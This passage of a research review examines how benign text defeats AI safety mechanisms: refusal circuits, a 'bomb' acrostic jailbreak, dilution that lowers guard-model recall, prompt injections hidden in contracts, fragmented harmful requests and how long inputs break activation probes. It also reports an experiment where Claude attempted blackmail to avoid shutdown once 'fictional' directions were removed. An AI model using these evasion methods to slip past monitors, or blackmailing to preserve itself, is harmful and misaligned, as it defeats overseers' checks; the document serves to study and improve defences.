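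So benign content can switch off a refusal in an ordinary prompt. However, that kind of refusal is for questions the model can't answer. Evidence from the prompt turns off the "can't answer" features, but it seems to turn on the features that lead the model to refuse harmful requests. In that circuit, features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which then lead to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns about the separate dangers in pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal. An attacker would therefore need benign features that inhibit the harm features, and the Batkin and Jordan prompts don't show that such connections exist.

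### Late recognition in a jailbreak

The same study includes a jailbreak that worked for a different reason. The prompt asks Claude to join the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word, began to explain, and then refused to continue when it started its next sentence.

The attribution graph suggests that Claude had not understood the word before writing it, so there was no alarm to suppress. Separate features for each letter promoted parts of the output, and no feature combined them into the idea of a bomb. Claude could recognise the harmful topic only once the word was in its answer.

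Even then, recognition was slow. On the word itself, the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their activation on a direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude had registered the topic but had not yet connected it with the instruction to make something. They tested this by activating a "making a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. The "harmful request" features became active, and Claude could refuse at once. The route from recognition to refusal was therefore working, and what it lacked was input. (A boost that large might also have overpowered some opposing signal, so the test doesn't exclude cancellation by itself.)

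A few words later, the "making a bomb" features had risen to about 80 percent of their usual strength, yet the chance that Claude would break off with a direct refusal was only about 5 percent. Claude had recognised the request by then, but it was mid-sentence, and its tendency to stay grammatical and consistent favoured finishing the sentence. This stage looks more like overshadowing. One jailbreak can involve a failure to recognise harm at first and a competing tendency afterwards, and a single measurement at the end of the prompt would capture only the first.

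Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended to one token instead of another, and they would miss diversion. They are also poor at showing why a feature stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The Jacobian lens

Benign content can defeat a safety feature by activating features that inhibit it, or by competing with it for limited space. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that Claude has a small internal workspace, which holds concepts that the model can put into words and reason with. They compare it to global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which many brain processes share information through a channel of limited capacity.

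They found the workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each entry of the residual stream in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes an entry in an earlier layer. Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and let h_final be the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged the Jacobian over both tokens and over 1,000 texts:

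J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

They then applied this average to an activation and converted the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from how one prompt happens to use a concept.

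The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens therefore identifies directions that the model uses, whereas an ordinary probe may find directions that it doesn't.

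Its main weakness is that it has only one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears in pieces or not at all.

### How much the workspace holds

Gurnee and colleagues measured the workspace's capacity by rebuilding activations from as few lens directions as possible. They added directions until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median number of directions was about 25 in the layers where the workspace operates, which run from roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. These directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

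A component that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect. Feed-forward blocks amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also split concept representations into a part inside the workspace, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the workspace part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder scaled to the same size. A safety signal weakened by dilution could therefore still affect the model's output if it lies along a direction that later layers amplify.

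Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the workspace's capacity at a few dozen concepts. That is probably too high, because several directions can represent a single idea. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that 25 is far above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, and likewise suggest that many of the 25 are facets of one object or scene.

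Lists of words give a better idea of the limit. Claude read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many of the listed words ranked among the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present, with one or two in any single layer. When they belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including animals Claude had not yet read. Claude seems to have represented the category, which made the individual words rank highly too.

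### Competition for a place

The lists also show one topic replacing another. After eight animals, a single colour filled the readout with colours and removed most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 related words, each category disappeared from the readout within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after Claude had read them, so the change of topic, not the passage of time, removed them.

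This resembles what an attacker would want from benign text, but the experiment ranks words, and a word can fall in a ranking without its score dropping. Suppose "shark" stays at a score of 8 while 25 colour words rise from 2 to 9. "Shark" drops out of the top 25, but a detector that read its score directly would still find it. To show that colours suppress animals, researchers would have to report the scores for the animal directions before and after the switch.

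Gurnee and colleagues report only "some degree of competition" for the workspace. In their most direct test, Claude copies a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as 3² − 2. The researchers took the tokens where words for one task ranked in the top ten and measured how often words for the other did too. They compared this with the second task's presence under a separate prompt that assigned it alone.

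| Tasks held at once | Chance that the second is also present | Chance expected without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token almost as often as expected, so the top ten can evidently hold both, but a concept and a calculated answer rarely appeared together. In the printed example they alternated, with fruit at one token and the answer at another. The overall effect was modest, as the calculated answer still ranked in the top five somewhere in the response in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude had only the calculation to do.

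If safety concepts behave like this, benign work might keep them out of the workspace at some tokens but not throughout the prompt. Sharing the workspace also weakened the calculation more than the concept. Judging whether a request is harmful can take several steps, as arithmetic does, so that judgment may be more vulnerable than a safety concept. This is a guess, since the test involved only fruit, animals and sums.

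Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind. They write that the human workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which is why people absorbed in a task can miss someone dressed as a gorilla. If Claude missed a harmful sentence because benign work occupied its workspace, that would be a strong form of the overshadowing proposal. After seeing the new results, they describe the loss of performance as moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

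Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence that entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. They fed Claude blends of two country names, made by mixing the names' input vectors in different proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the mixture. From about the start of the workspace, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Claude might resolve a request with both a harmful and a harmless reading in the same way, and if the harmless reading won, little trace of the harmful one would remain. Claude would then fail to recognise the harm because the two readings had competed. However, the two countries competed to be the meaning of one word, whereas an attacker's padding and a harmful request are separate pieces of text.

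### Whether benign content displaces a safety concept

None of these experiments shows benign content pushing out a safety concept. In some examples, safety concepts enter the workspace while Claude reads about something else. In one, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", before any request, the top words included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same model had only words like "pain" and "feels" there. But these prompts are short, and nothing in them was meant to compete with the warning.

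Another experiment is relevant to the idea that fiction suppresses safety features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Recognising the scene as invented had therefore helped to prevent blackmail. This may not apply when a user presents a harmful request as a story, because many of the removed directions were for words about being tested.

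Claude might still refuse even if a safety feature is displaced from the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace, and refusal may be well-practised. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) reports a possible case in a model with half a billion parameters. After training on examples of refusal, the model refused harmful requests, but a lens readout no longer distinguished dangerous prompts from safe ones. The workspace may be poorly developed in such a small model, so this is weak evidence about Claude.

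Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the workspace, so nobody can calculate which benign text would keep a warning out of it. Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, could calculate the best attack on their small networks.

### Comparing dangerous and safe prompts

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) used the lens to measure how well models recognise danger before they answer. Its protocol, JADR, takes the 100 highest-ranked tokens in every layer at the last token of the prompt. It counts how many are on a fixed list of 170 safety words covering refusal, risk and illegality, then adds up the counts across layers.

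They compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 safe ones that contain alarming words. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher count than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 means the counts separate the two groups no better than chance. The table shows this score and the share of dangerous prompts that received an answer an automated grader judged harmful.

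| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The developers of the Qwen3 4B version with extra safety training had trained it to avoid flat refusals. It typically called the request illegal and then offered an alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader mistook many of these answers for harmful ones, which would explain why the model appears to recognise danger and help anyway.

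They interpret the low score in the last row as a loss of danger recognition, but this is uncertain because the word list mixes words about danger with words of refusal. The lens finds words that a model is disposed to produce, and removing the refusal direction makes a model less disposed to produce refusal words, whether or not it recognises the harm. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal, so the two kinds of word should have separate scores. JADR stores the ranked tokens, so researchers could rescore the existing results with two lists.

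Adding words for dangerous things to the list would not solve the problem, because a word such as "phishing" may reflect knowledge of the subject rather than a judgement that the request is dangerous. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *DANGERLENS* that models with equally low rates of harmful answers can differ in how many harmful goals and methods the lens reveals.

Prosvirnin and colleagues did not surround the dangerous prompts with benign text. If someone did and the score fell, the drop could have at least three explanations. Benign words could have taken the 100 places without weakening the safety words, the safety words could have appeared at an earlier token, or the model could have lost the signal. The safe prompts would need the same surrounding text as a control.

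Mosafer comes closest to this test, reporting that adversarial suffixes optimised against a lens-based monitor suppressed the monitor's reading of the prompt in every model tested. The suffixes came from a search for text that lowers this reading, so they don't show that ordinary benign text would do the same.

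## Guard models and harmful passages in long benign text

A large enough amount of benign text could hide a harmful passage by dilution, without activating any particular competing feature. Guard models are a good place to test this because each classifies a text as a whole, and developers train and evaluate them almost entirely on short texts.

### The arithmetic of attention dilution

Suppose an attention head gives one harmful token a score 5 higher than each of n harmless tokens. After the softmax, the harmful token's share of the head's attention is

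e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the share is 37 percent when n is 250 and 0.5 percent when n is 32,000. To keep a share p, the head needs a lead of

log n + log(p / (1 − p))

Holding 37 percent among 32,000 harmless tokens therefore requires a lead of about 9.9. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth and adds that harmless tokens vary in their scores, so a longer text contains more that score highly by chance. A head also can't raise its scores without limit. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that softmax attention with bounded scores must spread out as the text grows, but a sparse alternative, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, can avoid this.

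In the worked example, every harmless token trails by the same amount. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, dropped this assumption. They let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, and defined

Λ = the largest value of log N(t) / t, over all gaps t above zero

If a model multiplies its scores by much less than Λ, no token stands out, and if it multiplies them by much more, one token gets nearly all the attention. In the example, Λ is about 1.1 for 250 harmless tokens and 2.1 for 32,000, so an ordinary multiplier of 1 is nearly enough for the short text but not for the long one.

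With realistic scores, the multiplier may have to grow faster or slower than log n. Hayase and Karakida found that the best multiplier grew roughly as the square root of log n in a small model they trained, and as (log n)² or faster in Qwen-7B-Chat. The simple formula therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size in a particular guard model.

Evidence can be diluted in the residual stream as well as in attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so evidence from an early layer makes up a shrinking fraction of what later layers read.

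### Recall at 32,000 words

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them at both strict and loose settings, making 15 configurations. They inserted short passages labelled safe or unsafe, taken from public safety datasets, into Wikipedia text, for total lengths of 256 to 32,768 words. They first discarded any Wikipedia extract that at least one of several guard models classified as unsafe.

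Mean recall on unsafe text fell from 76.0 percent at the shortest length to 25.1 percent at the longest. This mean counts each model once, at its strict setting if it had one. The table shows recall for seven of the guards, in percent.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
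| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| NemotronReasoning 4B | 77.2 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Recall on safe text rose in 11 of the 15 configurations, so most guards became more likely to answer "safe" whatever the passage contained. A few also stopped giving usable answers. At the longest length, 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format. The researchers counted these as errors, so formatting failures partly explain its near-zero recall.

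Length itself could also lower recall, for instance if a text is longer than those the guard was trained on. To separate this effect from dilution, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage. Mean recall fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent. Length alone therefore accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost with benign filler, and dilution seems to explain most of the remaining 33. This comparison may somewhat exaggerate the effect of dilution, because repeating the passage also gives the guard many more chances to detect it.

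If dilution is the cause, the kind of filler should matter little. Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with other filler, and recall in six guards fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage reduced recall by 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. They suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the subject.

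Position mattered much more. In texts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher for harmful prompts at the very start or end than for those in between. The softmax formula has no term for position, so the number of harmless tokens can't explain this gap. Guards may give higher scores to tokens near the start and end, where instructions usually appear in a chat.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six of the guards from the last token of the input, where the guard produces its verdict. They averaged it over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest texts, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler rose. When copies of the passage filled the text instead, attention to the harmful material rose.

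The decline is modest for a 128-fold increase in length, but a harmful passage contains many tokens. If 50 harmful tokens each had a lead of 5, their combined share would fall from 97 percent among 250 harmless tokens to 19 percent among 32,000, also a factor of about 5.

A guard's margin is its score for answering "unsafe" minus its score for answering "safe". On harmful texts with benign filler, the margin fell in all six guards, and in several it often became negative, which changes the verdict to "safe". With repeated passages, the margin did not consistently fall.

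Attention, margin and recall could all fall as text gets longer without causing one another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the part of each that length predicts. They had 48 data points, one for each of six guards at each of eight lengths.

| Link | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
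| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The correlations fit the proposed chain, though Chen and colleagues caution that they don't prove causation. Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, since a positive margin produces the answer "unsafe". Controlling for length also doesn't remove constant differences between the guards. If some guards always attend more to harmful passages and also have larger margins, attention and margin would correlate even if dilution had no effect.

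Interventions provide better evidence. On texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards had a recall of 47.8 percent. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the chat template, recall rose to 70.2 percent. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0 percent. Shortening the visible text was therefore not enough to raise recall, and the harmful passage had to be isolated from its surroundings.

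In this experiment, the guards missed about 30 percent of harmful passages even with no filler in view, which dilution can't explain. They also called 24 percent of the texts unsafe when the harmful passage was hidden, so some of the original 47.8 percent probably came from false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also intervened on the 5 percent of heads in each guard that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler. Most of these heads were a little past the middle of the network. Training the guards had mainly strengthened heads that already favoured harmful passages in the underlying models. Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

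These heads clearly contribute, but even the largest boost recovered less than a third of the 22 points gained by showing the model the passage alone. The intervention changed only what the last token attends to. Tokens between the passage and the end also attend to the passage and pass information on, so the signal could have weakened before it reached the last token.

### Chunking and sharpening

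One simple response to dilution is to split the text into chunks, have the guard judge each one, and flag the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. Chen and colleagues compared this with attention sharpening, which requires access to the guard's weights. Sharpening divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number below 1 before the softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every lead. In the worked example, the harmful token's lead rises from 5 to 10, and its share of attention among 32,000 other tokens rises from 0.5 to 41 percent.

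They chose the chunk size or sharpening strength based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. The table gives averages for the six guards on held-out texts of all lengths. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Method | F1 on unsafe text | False alarms on safe text | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
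| Chunking | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

Chunking detects more harm but raises many more false alarms, because the guard can wrongly flag any chunk. If a guard had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless chunk, it would flag 47 percent of harmless texts split into 64 chunks. In the tests on the longest safe texts, false alarms reached 35 percent with 512-word chunks and 75 percent with 64-word chunks. The procedure also kept every "unsafe" verdict from the guard's ordinary run, so neither method could correct a false alarm from that run.

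The benefit of chunking depended on how badly the guard had failed without it. Across five test sets, chunking improved NemotronGuard V3 by 40 points on average and PolyGuard not at all. Chunking also raised recall on many-shot jailbreaks to 100 percent in all six guards. One of them, YuFeng-XGuard, had started at only 10.6 percent because the examples in the prompt led it to give unusable answers 88 percent of the time, not because of dilution. The many-shot test set contains no safe texts, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms chunking caused.

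### Benign text as evidence of safety

Filler can draw attention away from a harmful token and also push the margin toward "safe". Suppose a harmful token would add 10 to the margin if it received all of a head's attention, and filler would add nothing. The head adds 3.7 when 37 percent of its attention is on the harmful token and 0.05 when 0.5 percent is, so the signal fades but never changes sign. If filler would instead contribute −1, the totals are about 3.1 and −0.9, so the head favours "safe" in the second case. This combines dilution with a weak form of cancellation. The guards' growing preference for "safe" is consistent with either dilution alone or this combination.

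*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found signs that benign text does count as evidence of safety. The paper studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system adds relevant documents to a user's question before a model answers. Five guard models judged 6,795 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia documents. The documents changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average, and 72 percent of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged answers instead of questions, 8.4 percent of the verdicts changed.

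On harmless questions that sound risky, the same procedure mostly corrected mistakes by turning the guards' false alarms into "safe" verdicts. Benign documents therefore pushed verdicts towards "safe" in both cases. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informative text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a text is complicated.

One document caused most of the changes in verdict, and increasing the number to ten added few, which seems to conflict with the steady decline in *LongGuard*. But as documents were added, more of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55 percent with one document to 95 percent with ten. The template used by She and colleagues may also have helped the guard models, since it keeps the question separate from the documents, whereas Chen and colleagues placed the passage inside continuous text.

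### A guard that mostly holds up

Recall does not always collapse on long texts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 5 points of recall between the shortest texts and those of 16,384 words, and 15 points between the shortest and the longest. About 6.5 percent of its outputs at the longest length were unusable, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

Gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict differently from most guards. It reads a policy supplied with the text and reasons in writing before it labels the content, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). This could counter dilution, because a model that restates a suspicious passage in its reasoning creates a new copy of the evidence close to where it produces the label.

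However, two other guards that reason before answering did much worse: GuardReasoner lost 44 points and NemotronReasoning lost 63. A study by She and colleagues found that giving the related model gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The resilience of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard may therefore be due more to its size or its underlying model than to its reasoning. It has 20 billion parameters, while the other guards in *LongGuard* have 4 to 12 billion. Chen and colleagues did not include it in their internal analysis, so nobody has shown whether its attention resists dilution or its reasoning makes up for the loss.

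Using such a guard everywhere would take a lot of time and compute. OpenAI describes the model as slow and demanding to run, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own internal version examines. If dilution makes a small classifier miss a harmful passage, the more robust guard may never receive it.

### Dilution and failure to recognise

A guard may miss a buried passage because of the surrounding text, or because it doesn't recognise that kind of passage even on its own. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, separated these explanations by testing the same text alone and in context. They studied 11 small guards that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to manipulate a model that reads it. The documents were legal contracts, which most of the guards read in windows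 of 512 tokens.

ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four instructions written in ordinary chat language when they stood alone, but only 2 percent of contracts containing those three. PIGuard flagged all four alone and 54 percent of the contracts containing them. A few hundred tokens of surrounding text were evidently enough to often keep the guards from flagging instructions they could recognise alone.

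The guards failed differently on instructions written in legal language. Of the seven guards that left most ordinary contracts unflagged, none detected a majority of these instructions, even in isolation. Shorter chunks would not help much here, because the guards lack the representation needed to detect these instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to consider whom an instruction addresses and what it would do, scored every contract higher with an inserted instruction than without one and flagged none of the originals.

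A model may still detect that a text contains harm when it struggles to identify the harmful passages. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and reported which were hateful, offensive or toxic. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones lowered both recall and precision. But the proportion of sentences the models labelled harmful stayed close to the true proportion, so they were better at estimating the number of harmful sentences than at identifying them.

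Such an estimate might be enough for a guard that only has to give one verdict. But harmful sentences made up at least 5 percent of these lists, while a short passage in the longest *LongGuard* texts could make up less than 0.5 percent. The sentences also came from unrelated social media posts and comments, so the lists did not read like real documents.

### Harmful aims in fragments

Chunking relies on at least one chunk looking harmful by itself. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested a case where this may not hold in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four incomplete fragments, scattered the fragments through the text of books and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. They tested 15 chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no guard models. The table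 shows the average percentage of responses that did not fully carry out the harmful request.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Split into fragments | 55 | 43 | 42 |

When the request appeared in full, 64,000 tokens of text made little difference on average, unlike with the guards. These models are generally larger than the guards, and the task may also protect them. Answering the question requires using the inserted facts, so the model has to find the harmful request first. A guard reading an ordinary document has no question directing it to the harmful passage.

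Most of the failure with fragments occurred before any text was added, so dilution can't be the main cause. The models also seemed able to combine the pieces. Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way, and at 64,000 tokens gpt-oss-20b reconstructed 95 to 100 percent of them. On harmful requests split the same way, only 40 to 53 percent of its responses were safe. This suggests that the model could often reconstruct a harmful aim without refusing, though it doesn't prove that it reconstructed every one.

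More reasoning helped considerably. With 64,000 tokens of text, safe responses from gpt-oss-120b rose from 12 percent at low effort to 63 percent at high effort. With 16,000 tokens, the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b showed that it failed to recognise the combined aim as harmful in 73 percent of all cases at low effort, but in only 13 percent with more reasoning. At low effort, then, most failures occurred because the model did not recognise the harm. However, Fu and colleagues cite reports that long stretches of benign reasoning can weaken refusal.

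## Activation probes on long inputs

A probe scores every token separately, so a harmful passage can score as high inside a long document as it would alone. The detector may still miss the passage, depending on how it combines thousands of token scores into one verdict. The method of combining scores largely determines whether extra benign text causes missed attacks or false alarms.

### Averages and maxima

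Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 consecutive tokens that each score +8, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is +0.8. Longer inputs dilute the request's score, so the average falls to zero at 180 tokens, where the alarm stops, and to −0.82 at 1,000.

Lowering the threshold for longer inputs would help only up to a certain length. The request raises the total score by 180 compared with benign text of the same length. If benign token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total's standard deviation is about 32 for 1,000 tokens and about 950 for 900,000. An increase of 180 is therefore easy to detect in the shorter text but too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the longer one.

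A maximum avoids this problem. If the probe averages every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, the score is 8 however long the input is. But a maximum can only rise as text is added, and so can the risk of a false alarm. Consider a rule that takes the highest single token, and suppose each benign token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

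1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a probe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each token, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 percent for a 1,000-token input and 99.99 percent for a 900,000-token input. To keep it at 1 percent for the longer input, the chance per token would have to be about 1 in 90 million.

Once nearly every long input exceeds the threshold, the verdict is saturated, because adding a harmful request can't change it. The score may not change either. If a benign file already contains a token that scores 9, adding a request that scores 8 leaves the maximum at 9.

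Short windows reduce the number of false alarms. A ten-token window with one stray token at +8 and nine tokens at −1 averages −0.1, so a false alarm requires two stray tokens in the same window. If stray tokens occurred independently, this would happen in fewer than 0.1 percent of 900,000-token inputs. But real mistakes tend to cluster. A file of legitimate security code has many suspicious-looking tokens side by side, and averaging over a window does little to remove the resulting false alarms.

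### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and chose each probe's threshold using short prompts. For the long-input tests, they combined requests with code from public repositories, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The benign long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

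The probes combined the token scores in different ways:

- The mean linear probe averages the scores of all tokens.
- The attention probe first passes each activation through a small network. It then takes a weighted average over the whole input, with weights from a softmax.
- The moving-average probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports its highest value.
- MultiMax has several heads, each of which takes its highest value at any token. The probe adds these maxima together.
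- The windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and reports the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further experiments.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column covers short attacks that another model rewrote as stories, and the last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
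|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 |
| Moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 14.15 |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 44.78 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 38.52 |
| Windowed (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |

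The mean linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, as expected, because averaging over a long input dilutes the signal. The training setup suited larger probes, so a better-tuned linear probe might have done better on short prompts, but tuning would not have removed the dilution on long ones.

The attention probe did little better on long attacks, because its softmax dilutes evidence as a guard model's attention heads do. Suppose the 20 harmful tokens each have an attention score 5 higher than the others. In 1,000 tokens, they get 75 percent of the weight together, and the weighted average is +5.8. In 900,000 tokens, they get 0.3 percent, and the average is −0.97. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, this probe raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed most of the attacks, although they write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on such inputs.

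MultiMax with 20 heads shows the opposite failure. It caught every long attack, but its alarms were weak evidence of an attack. An alarm from this probe raises the odds that a prompt is an attack by a factor of 1.2, compared with about 79 for the windowed probe. This factor is the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of benign prompts flagged.

Something besides the maximum contributed to those false alarms, since the version with 10 heads flagged only 7.76 percent of long benign prompts. Results for probes of this type varied widely between training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on validation prompts. Those prompts were all short, so they could have kept a run that failed on long ones. A higher threshold for long inputs would also have reduced the false alarms, though the published figures don't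 show how many attacks the probe would then have missed.

The dilution results depend less on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in choosing thresholds, the mean probe missed all the long attacks and the attention probe missed 92.21 percent. The windowed probe missed 9.96 percent and flagged 0.37 percent of long benign prompts.

The windowed probe resists dilution because the softmax normalizes weights over only ten tokens at a time. It is more vulnerable to stray tokens than a plain window average, because one token can take most of the weight. For example, if one token has a probe score of +8, its nine neighbours each have −1, and its attention score is 3 higher than theirs, it receives 69 percent of the weight and raises the window's weighted average to +5.2.

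### Training on long prompts, or deferring to a larger model

An attention probe can learn to handle long inputs if its training data includes them. The version trained on long prompts missed only 1.34 percent of long attacks. In the worked example, the harmful tokens would need an attention lead of about 11.8 instead of 5 to keep 75 percent of the weight in a 900,000-token input. Training on short prompts does not push the probe to learn such a large lead.

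This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A prompt of a million tokens produces a million activation vectors, and a full set of such prompts does not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The software has to keep moving data in and out. The expense grows when developers want to compare many designs. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 probes. It started from an attention probe and arrived at rules based on maxima. The final design missed 4.76 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.72 percent of long benign prompts. Its overall error was close to that of the attention probe trained on long prompts. (The search itself used some long prompts to compare designs, but not to train them.)

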